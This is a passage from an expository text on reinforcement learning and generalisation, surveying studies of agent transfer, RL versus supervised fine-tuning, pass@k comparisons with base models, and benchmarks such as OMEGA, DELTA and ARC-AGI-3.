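Unlike the DeepMind agents, which started from nothing, a language model already has broad knowledge when reinforcement learning begins. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time and tested them in that environment and four others. The five environments were WebShop (finding products in an online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in the game Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid of rooms).

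The table gives the change in score, in points out of 100, compared with the model before training.

| Trained in | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
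| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Averaged over the five rows, training raised the score in the same environment by 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one, but in the other environments by only a little over 3 points for each. Training transferred much better to new difficulty levels within an environment. When the 7B model trained only on WebShop tasks that were easy for it, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

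The largest loss came after training on BabyAI, when the 7B model's score on WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step. The model came to depend on the list, which is a shortcut in the sense used here, and then struggled to choose valid actions in environments that don't provide one. This can't fully explain the loss, because the 3B model's WebShop score rose by 13 points after the same training. TextCraft also gave the worst transfer of the five for the 3B model and the best for the 7B model, so the averages for single environments don't reliably predict which training transfers.

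A defender of varied training could reply that training on one environment is the narrow kind they expect to transfer poorly. Xi and colleagues did train the 7B model on two environments in turn and test it on the remaining three, with mixed results. The model scored 38.3 on WebShop after training on TextCraft alone, but 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. The order of training also mattered, as BabyAI followed by SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse. Two environments are still very few, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of training on hundreds.

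### Longer problems and changed rules

Reasoning problems test numerical range more cleanly because a program can set their length exactly. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models on short problems and tested them on longer ones. One kind is a chain of comparisons: Ann has five apples, Ben has three more than Ann, Cat has two fewer than Ben, and so on. Each comparison adds a step. Training covered one to five steps, and the test went up to 18. The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the model for correct ones. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

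| Model | 5 steps (%) | 10 steps (%) | 11 to 18 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 39 → 90 | 5 → 60 | 3 → 27 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 75 → 98 | 62 → 94 | 44 → 87 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 66 → 80 | 33 → 53 | 20 → 28 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 98 → 98 | 83 → 88 | 69 → 75 |

This is real transfer beyond the largest trained value. Training raised the 3B Llama model's accuracy by 23 points at five steps, the edge of the trained range, and by 43 points on problems of 11 steps or more. Accuracy still fell as the problems got longer, and Mordig and colleagues take this to mean that the models had not fully learned the underlying rules. The order in which the models were given easy and hard problems made no consistent difference, whereas the choice of tasks mattered a great deal in the DeepMind projects. A language model that already solves many of the problems may have less need to start with easy ones.

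Mordig and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions instead of finding its own. It sometimes helped less than reinforcement learning. On two other kinds of problem, adding many quantities and working out which characters in a puzzle are lying, it could make the model less accurate on longer problems than it was before training.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made this contrast famous in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. In one of their tasks, a card game, the model has to make 24 by combining the values of four cards with arithmetic. The jack, queen and king either all count as 10 or count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states which rule applies. The rule changes between training and testing.

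If a king is worth 10, adding a king, an eight, a four and a two gives 24. If the king is worth 13, the sum is 27, and the model needs something like 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4 to make 24. A model that has only learned which formulas go with which cards will therefore fail under the other rule. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, with more training, reinforcement learning kept improving scores under the unseen rule, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them even as it raised scores under the familiar one. Chu and colleagues found the same contrast in a visual navigation task. They still needed some supervised fine-tuning first, to get the model to write its answers in a consistent format.

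Critics have since argued that the difference lies in the training data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) point out that supervised training often uses the same instructions throughout, so a model can ignore them and keep following the old rule. When the researchers varied the instructions, supervised models could follow new ones. When they also trained on solutions with written-out reasoning, the models handled harder problems too, and matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks.

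Another difference is that a model generates many attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, whereas supervised training may give it only one solution. When Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same total budget of generated attempts in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning. It did better when its solutions came from a careful mixture of sources.

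*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that the experiments behind the original claim were run under widely different conditions. For instance, Chu and colleagues trained without long written-out reasoning, and another influential study trained only briefly. Many comparisons also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is separate from whether it gained new ones that generalise.

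These criticisms weaken the case for reinforcement learning itself but strengthen the case for varied training. In experiments by Lin and Hou and their colleagues, supervised models improved when they were trained on more varied instructions or solutions. Reinforcement learning may generalise well partly because it produces such variety without anyone having to plan it.

### ARC-AGI-3

A stricter test would use environments unlike anything in a model's training. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to do this with small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the goal as well as the moves. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

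By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on that setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Only the setup changed between Astra's two scores, so a low score can partly reflect how a model is connected to the games.

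The rise from under 1 per cent to over 70 per cent in eight months shows that such models can handle unfamiliar games. The cause is harder to establish because, apart from the adapted setup, the scores don't show how the developers prepared the later models. If the developers trained them on large numbers of similar games, the result resembles CoinRun on a larger scale; otherwise, it is much stronger evidence of transfer to new problem types.

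### Does variety only move the boundary?

The main objection to this view is that varied training may widen the range an agent can handle without enabling it to generalise beyond that range. XLand's agent could play a huge number of new games but still walked into the first chasm it met. Packer and colleagues' agents likewise did better, on average, at new values inside their training range than at values beyond it.

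An experiment that varied two physical parameters shows what such a boundary can look like. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control three simulated robots and an inverted pendulum. For the robots, the parameters were torso mass and floor friction. The agents trained only at the default values, but the researchers repeatedly adjusted the training reward to favour policies that scored well in 25 other settings, with parameters between 0.1 and 3 times the default. They then tested the policies on a 15-by-15 grid of settings that reached 4.5 times the default.

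On most tasks the policies still scored well when one parameter went above 3 and the other stayed in range, but scores dropped sharply when both went far above 3. A tester who changed one parameter at a time would have concluded that the policies extrapolate well. The result also suggests why adding variety can take a lot of training. With ten values for each parameter, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and six give a million, so no training set will cover them all.

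The study can't show that the policies lacked a rule they could have learned, because a very heavy robot on a very rough floor may be harder to move, and the researchers trained no agent in those conditions to find out. They also kept the best of 60 candidate policies in each round, so some of the gain over ordinary PPO may come from selection rather than the adjusted reward. With only five runs per method, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

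Variety can also get in the way of learning. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In many of them, random noise altered the probabilities of what would happen next, so a ghost could occasionally make a move that the normal game doesn't allow. The noise changed before each game. One agent trained with noise and another without, and both then played games with noise. In several variants the agent trained without noise did better, much as a tennis player might learn the basic strokes faster indoors. The same happened in some games where the ghosts could teleport or the opponent's paddle followed the ball.

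The effect tended to appear when both agents had tried similar actions in the same situations during training. When they had explored differently, the agent trained with noise usually did better. Training in the test conditions therefore seems to matter most when it leads the agent into situations it would otherwise miss.

Most of these agents stored a separate value for every combination of state and action and trained for only 1,000 episodes. Such an agent learns nothing about one state from another, so the argument that variety favours general rules over memorisation doesn't apply to it, and noise mainly makes its estimates less reliable. By contrast, Cobbe and colleagues found that noise helped in CoinRun, where a neural network could share what it learned across levels. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its performance on new levels more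 than any of the standard methods against overfitting that they tried. Bono and colleagues leave open whether their effect extends to deep networks.

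## The view that reinforcement learning selects skills the model already had

A language model starts reinforcement learning with broad knowledge from pretraining, its earlier training on large amounts of text. Some researchers therefore think that reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. On this view, a model that solves long problems after training on short ones could already solve the long ones before the training, but rarely did.

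The training method gives this view some support. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The update makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new method therefore provide no signal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that ordinary training of this kind can only exploit, preserve or collapse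 what is already in the model's distribution of answers.

However, this argument considers one problem at a time. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so reinforcing a success on an easier problem can change what it writes on a harder one. Only experiments can show whether such changes ever accumulate into a new skill.

### Pass@k

The usual experiment compares the trained model with its base model, which is the same model before reinforcement learning, and gives both of them many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, then

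$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each answer has a 2 per cent chance of being right (p = 0.02), a batch of 100 answers contains at least one right answer 87 per cent of the time. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 5 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. The trained model solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

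| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k (%) | Trained model, pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| 21 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 93.1 | 50.0 |

With one attempt, the trained model scores almost 13 times as high as the base model. The base model overtakes the trained model at 21 attempts because it can still solve the second problem.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw n answers, count the number c that are correct, and work out how often a random choice of k of those answers would include a correct one:

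$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 3, this gives 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with images. Other groups had released most of the trained models. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them, usually once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at k = 128.

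The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on a separate benchmark, MATH500.

| GRPO training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 (%) | Omni-MATH, k = 256 (%) | MATH500, k = 1 (%) | MATH500, k = 256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
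| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the single-attempt (k = 1) scores and hardly changed the scores at k = 256. Another 300 steps raised the Omni-MATH score by three points at k = 1 and lowered it by more than four at k = 256. The base model doesn't always score higher at k = 256, though. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's score on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH500.

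For some benchmarks, they also listed which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. On part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

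A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to problems it rarely solved. The model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 5 of 6 on the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. A published problem may also have been in the base model's pretraining data, in which case a correct answer is weaker evidence of skill.

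These tests didn't vary a number beyond its training range, but they suggest another reading of the experiments that did. In the experiments by Mordig and colleagues, for example, the smaller Llama model's accuracy on ten-step problems rose from 5 to 60 per cent. The initial 5 per cent is an average, so it doesn't show how the base model's successes were spread across problems. If the base model had a 5 per cent chance on every problem, it would have solved 96 per cent of them within 64 attempts, and training may only have made its rare successes common. If it always solved one problem in twenty and never solved the others, most of the rise would be new ability.

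Averages also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others it had solved no longer were. The average could therefore fall even though the model had learned to solve new problems. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise concludes that a crossover shows how training moves probability between problems, not that the base model sets an absolute ceiling.

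### OMEGA: larger numbers, combined skills and new methods

A benchmark that mixes many kinds of problem can't show which skills improved. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the *OMEGA* benchmark from 40 templates in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. A program fills in the details of each problem and computes the answer. Each template has its own measure of complexity, such as the size of a matrix, the number of corners of a polygon, or the logarithm of the answer, and the researchers divided each measure into levels.

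They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time and tested three kinds of generalisation.

The first, called exploratory, changes only the complexity. The model trains on levels 1 and 2 and is tested on higher ones. For example, it might learn to count the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, then have to do the same for a twelve-sided polygon.

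Compositional generalisation means combining two skills the model practised separately. For example, a model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

The transformative tests use problems that resemble the training problems but can't be solved by the same method. The training polynomials have roots that the model can find by trying a list of fractions. In one test problem, x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, the only candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them is a root. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in t⁵.

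The table gives examples of the change in accuracy after training.

| Kind of generalisation | Change on the trained kind of problem (points) | Change on the held-out kind (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Exploratory, geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Compositional | +16 on pattern matching, almost +70 on polygon rotation | little or none for most pairs, +15 for the best |
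| Transformative, matrix rank | +56 | −30 |

Larger numbers were the easiest change for the model, but the gains shrank quickly at higher levels. After training on levels 1 and 2 of the greatest-common-divisor problems, its accuracy rose from 6 to 10 per cent at level 3 but stayed at 3 per cent at level 5. Adding levels 3 and 4 to the training didn't improve accuracy at level 5.

Training on greatest common divisors and polynomial roots did not improve performance on problems that combined them. The gain from the best pairs depended on how well the two skills matched, since replacing one with a similar skill greatly reduced the gain.

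On the transformative problems, accuracy stayed close to zero in most settings. It rose by ten points in one setting, but the model was still using the familiar method and succeeded only on simple cases where that method happened to work. On the matrix problems, the base model already solved 70 per cent of the unusual cases, and training on the ordinary ones reduced this to about 40 per cent.

These results fit the selection view fairly well. Training made known methods more reliable, sometimes on harder problems too, but the model almost never found a different method. As with the Pong agents, though, nothing in its training favoured finding one. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the base model's success on problems and the gains from training, whereas on the selection view one might expect larger gains where the base model already had some success.

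They also tested four leading models of early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All four did very well at the lowest levels and fell to around zero at the highest. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores don't show where accuracy would collapse today. Errors have more chances to accumulate in longer solutions, so a fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the method.

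On the matrix problems, DeepSeek-R1 may not have used skills it had. In its wrong answers, calculation fell from about 65 per cent of the reasoning at level 1 to less than 40 per cent at level 7, and guesses about the answer replaced much of it. The calculations it did make were more accurate at the higher levels.

### DELTA: learning from no successes

Later in 2025, some of the same researchers presented evidence against the selection view in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They introduced DELTA, a set of programming problems that includes puzzles in a language invented for the test. They based the language on Manufactoria, an online game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. A program in the new language consists of nodes that remove a colour from the front of the tape or add one to the end. Solutions to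 the original game existed only as pictures, and the researchers wrote both new puzzles and a new syntax, so no model could have seen either during pretraining.

In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 tries each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress, as expected if it selects from skills the model already had.

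The researchers then trained the model in two stages:

1. They gave partial credit, with a reward equal to the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, when almost no program passed every test.
2. They switched to a reward only for fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of programs earned it. Then the success rate suddenly rose, and the trained model went on to solve nearly all of the 100 test puzzles.

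Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term for generalisation that appears abruptly after a long period without progress.

For the blue, red, red, red puzzle, a program from the base model rejects a robot as soon as a colour doesn't fit. It would reject the tape red, blue, red, red, red, even though the tape contains the sequence. A program from the trained model continues past the first red, and when it reaches a blue in the wrong place, it treats that blue as a possible new start of the sequence.

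Both answers describe the task as building a finite-state machine, a standard computer science method for tracking how much of a pattern has appeared so far. The base model therefore already knew the general approach but couldn't turn it into a working program. Whether training gave it a new skill depends on whether "skill" means knowing the approach or being able to implement it.

The base model's score of zero also doesn't rule out rare successes. The model made 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, or 12,800 in total, and a model that succeeded once in every 20,000 attempts would have a better than even chance of scoring zero. Training samples 768 answers per step, or about 346,000 in 450 steps, so it can find successes that the test missed. But ordinary training had failed from the same starting point, so any such successes were not enough without the partial credit.

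Even with partial credit, the model never produced a fully correct program for a harder family of puzzles, in which the program must put colours at the front of the tape. Practising on easier puzzles first could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles were closely related to the target family. Practice on matching patterns in the tape prepared the model for the family with hidden sequences, while equally difficult practice on comparing binary numbers did not.

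The transfer tests used a different task, in which the model writes a program to predict where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. The model trained on six features, including rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity, only at the basic difficulty. The base model could already solve some of the easiest problems, so these results don't show how far a skill transfers when the model starts out unable to solve any.

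| Test | Fully correct programs after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic difficulty, as in training | 70 to 85 |
| Exploratory: easy | 50 to 75 |
| Exploratory: medium | 15 to 50 |
| Exploratory: hard | below 10 |
| Compositional: two features in one scene | 60 to 70 |
| Transformative: paths that repeat exactly | near 0 |

Exploratory transfer weakened as the problems got harder, as it did in OMEGA, and transformative transfer was again almost absent. Compositional transfer was much better, even though the model had almost never solved the combined scenes before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that a programmer can often combine two features by joining two pieces of code, whereas OMEGA's mathematics problems required a new line of reasoning. How well a model combines skills may therefore depend as much on the subject as on the training method.

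In September 2025, GPT-5 was the only leading model tested that had much success on the medium Manufactoria puzzles, and none solved the hard ones. Like OMEGA's scores, these results apply only to the models available when the tests were run.

### Controlling what the model knew

It is hard to tell which skills a base model already had when its full training data is unknown. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) partly avoids this problem by controlling which solution methods a small Qwen model was shown before reinforcement learning. The paper uses arithmetic modulo 11, where the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, and replaces the numbers with symbols whose meanings change from problem to problem.

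Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result. For example, starting with 7, adding 3 and multiplying by 4 gives 40, which is 7 modulo 11. Other problems give the result and ask for the starting number, such as finding x when adding 3 and multiplying by 4 gives 7 modulo 11. The forward method applies the steps in order, which is natural for finding a result but leads to an equation when x is unknown. The backward method undoes the steps from the end, which is natural for finding x.

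The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model one or both methods on short problems of two to five steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on either short problems or long ones of six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on long problems.

| Methods taught | Question | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After training on short problems (%) | After training on long problems (%) |
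|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Find the result | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Find x | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward | Find the result | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Find x | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | Find the result | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | Find x | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

A model that had seen only one method never learned the other, even though the other would have earned far more reward. At first, a model that had seen both picked between them at random, and reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the question.

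The middle column shows how well the models extrapolate, because they were trained only on short problems. When the model could use either method, its accuracy at finding the result of a long problem rose from 64 to 92 per cent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute this gain to the model choosing the better method more often, rather than learning to handle larger problems. When only one method was available, training on short problems made the model slightly worse on long ones.

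Selection doesn't explain every result in the table. The model that knew only the backward method improved at finding x from 39 to 96 per cent when it trained on long problems. It had no other method to select, so it must have become better at using the one it had.

In another experiment, the researchers joined several of these problems into a chain, with each answer feeding into the next problem. A model that had seen chains of two before reinforcement learning could learn to solve chains of three to five, but one that had practised only the separate problems made no progress.

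Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found more flexibility in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, which used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines all the given numbers to reach a target. They used existing Qwen models without controlling their pretraining, but sampled many answers from the base models to see what they could already do. They then trained the models on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the smallest model solved 94 per cent of new puzzles with four numbers, 68 per cent with five and 41 per cent with six.

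The researchers also tested new combinations at familiar sizes. They removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, including the versions with a fourth number, and the model still learned to solve such puzzles. The base model could write expressions with this pattern but very rarely used them for the right puzzle, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. Training therefore seems to have taught the model when to use the pattern. Park and colleagues consider their results compatible with both views.

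Park and colleagues found that the shape of a solution can matter as much as its size. With the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, one way to make 24 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). The model has to write the first "8 ÷" before working out the harder part in the brackets. The smallest model was right 61 per cent of the time when it used this shape with division, and 88 per cent when it divided one pair of numbers by another. Ordinary puzzle generators produce far more sums than nested divisions, so the researchers sampled the patterns almost evenly. Otherwise, a high score on larger puzzles might mostly reflect long additions.

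Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went furthest in controlling prior knowledge by pretraining a model from scratch. Its only data were strings of letters and rules for replacing one piece of a string with another. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Pretraining covered only single replacements. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within a limited amount of output.

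At the two highest difficulty levels, writing out the replacements one at a time took more space than the limit allowed. The base model solved none of the 32 test problems at these levels in 1,024 attempts each. The trained model could solve such problems with 16 attempts, although its training had stopped at the third of the five levels. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a".

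Since the limit on output made these problems hard, a base model allowed longer outputs might have solved them one step at a time. Training added a shorter method built from rules the model already knew.

Pretraining still mattered a lot. When the model had rarely seen several shortening steps in a row, it didn't reliably learn to combine them, even if it had seen just as many such steps overall. This helps explain why the finite-field model couldn't learn to solve chains from separate parts. In both studies, reinforcement learning extended a way of combining steps only when the model had begun to learn it in earlier training.

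The same researchers repeated the main experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplified logic circuits. The model learned shortcuts that worked with new variable names, and in seven of nine test circuits it correctly used a shortcut that its training had never required.

### What each side concedes

Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current training methods. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, can give it abilities its base model lacked. They also leave open whether reinforcement learning could do the same with much longer training, or with practice in which the model acts repeatedly and gets feedback. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in their experiments, but they accept that other researchers appear to have produced some through prolonged training on hard problems.

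On the other side, the DELTA researchers accept that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing skills when the problems are easier or the training setup is weaker. Abdulsalam and colleagues accept that it builds procedures from ingredients learned in pretraining.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a new skill. If a base model can carry out every step of a solution but almost never combines them, one side can say that the model could already produce the complete solution, and the other can say that it had to learn to do so.

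## The view that a drop outside the range need not show a missing rule

Some researchers think a low score outside the training range is often weak evidence that the agent never learned the rule, because an agent can fail for other reasons. It may be unable to detect which number changed, or more than one policy may have worked well in training. It may have learned the right procedure but make errors carrying it out, or its network may produce poor outputs for input values it has never received. Each explanation leads to a prediction that a tester can check.

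The simplest check is to train a second agent on the test range, with the same algorithm and inputs. This specialist's score shows roughly how high a score is possible there. Suppose an agent scores 95 inside its training range and 40 outside, while the specialist scores 60 outside. Of the 55-point drop, about 35 points reflect a harder test and 20 are the agent's shortfall against the specialist. Witty and colleagues trained such specialists for Amidar, but Usaratniwart and colleagues trained none for their heaviest robots.

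A specialist may itself have trained badly, which would make the test look harder than it is. Where a tester can calculate perfect play, as in the heap game, this oracle is a better baseline.

### When the agent cannot see what changed

Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality requires one policy to be optimal on every task. A heap of 26 stones violates it when the agent can't see whether the move limit is three or four, because each limit has a different winning first move. The table shows how different agents do from that heap against a perfect opponent.

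| Agent | Wins with limit 3 | Wins with limit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on limit 3 | always | never |
| Trained on limit 4 | never | always |
| Trained on both, limit hidden | the two win rates add up to 100% at most | |
| Trained on both, limit shown | always | always |

Comparing two agents trained on both limits, one that observes the limit and one that doesn't, would reveal the problem here. If the limits are equally common, the agent that doesn't observe the limit wins at most half its games. Testing a specialist, such as the agent trained only on a limit of four, would not reveal the problem. That agent wins every game at its limit because it never has to distinguish that limit from another.

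Besides adding the parameter to the observation, Irpan and Song suggest letting the policy use its recent observations and actions. A simulated robot that sees its joint speeds at two successive moments can work out its acceleration and from that infer something about gravity. Memory helps less in the heap game, because the agent has to make its first move before it can infer the limit from the opponent's play.

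Even when the parameter is hidden from the agent, some policy has the highest average score across all the tasks. Irpan and Song accept that such a policy may be enough for a designer who wants a robust agent. But it need not be the best policy for any single task, so comparing it with a specialist for each task makes it look worse than it is.

Hidden parameters explain only part of the failures described earlier. On the Random version of Hopper, PPO fell 60 points short of a perfect success rate. EPOpt raised the success rate to about 81 per cent with the same observations, so the hidden parameters account for at most about 19 of those 60 points.

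### When the training tasks leave the answer open

An agent can lack information even when its observation contains everything it needs. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95 per cent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are.

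In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours using the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, although that was the worse choice in every training zoo.

The map settles where the otters are, but the robot has seen too few maps to know how to read them all. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a partly observed problem. Many possible environments M are compatible with the training data D. Each test episode is like a random draw from those environments, with the agent not knowing which one it is in. They call the result the epistemic partially observed Markov decision process, or epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. They prove that a policy's return in this process equals its expected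 return at test time:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid D\right]$$

Here P(M) is the prior, the probability of each environment before training. The result assumes this prior is right. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP may hedge or gather information, even if neither would help an agent that knew which environment it was in.

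Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, a standard collection with ten categories. The agent guesses the category of a picture, and each time it is wrong, it loses a point and guesses again. They trained a deep Q-network, which learned to give the same answer every time it saw the same picture. On a new picture, it therefore either guessed correctly the first time or repeated its mistake until the episode ended.

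They compared it with two variants. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, but both variants did better on new pictures.

Agents that are equally good at recognising clothes can score very differently, depending on what they do after a wrong guess. Suppose the first guess is right for 90 per cent of new pictures and an episode allows 20 guesses. An agent that repeats its wrong guess loses 20 points on one picture in ten, for an average score of −2. An agent that guesses at random after the first mistake averages about −0.9. An agent that tries the other nine categories in turn averages −0.5, even if it tries them in an arbitrary order.

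One control is to keep the trained network fixed and change only how its outputs become actions. If the score recovers, the network had already learned what it needed. Another is to train several agents on the same tasks with different random seeds. Where the agents act differently, the training tasks probably didn't determine what to do. In the relay experiments by Lan and colleagues, for example, each robot balanced in its own posture. Ghosh and colleagues built a training method, LEEP, around a group of policies trained on different samples of the tasks, and it improved scores on several games with generated levels.

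Their theory is better suited to new tasks drawn from the training distribution than to parameter values outside it. An agent that has played only with heaps of up to 20 stones has no direct evidence about a heap of 200. The formula still applies to the larger heap, but the best policy there depends mostly on the prior.

### When an agent slips while following a correct rule

Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of success is

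$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, it completes 20 steps without error 82 per cent of the time and 100 steps 37 per cent of the time. In the heap game with a limit of three, a player needs 20 correct moves to win from 79 stones and 100 to win from 399. Someone who knows the rule but miscounts once in a hundred moves would win far less often from the larger heap.

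A tester can distinguish this player from one who lacks the rule by setting up heaps of many sizes and scoring a single move from each. The player who miscounts is right 99 per cent of the time at every size, whereas the agent that memorised heaps of up to 20 is right 100 per cent of the time up to that size and 33 per cent above it. Repeating the same positions also helps, because random slips occur at different positions each time, while a gap in the rule produces errors at the same ones.

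Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task an agent can complete with success rate s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

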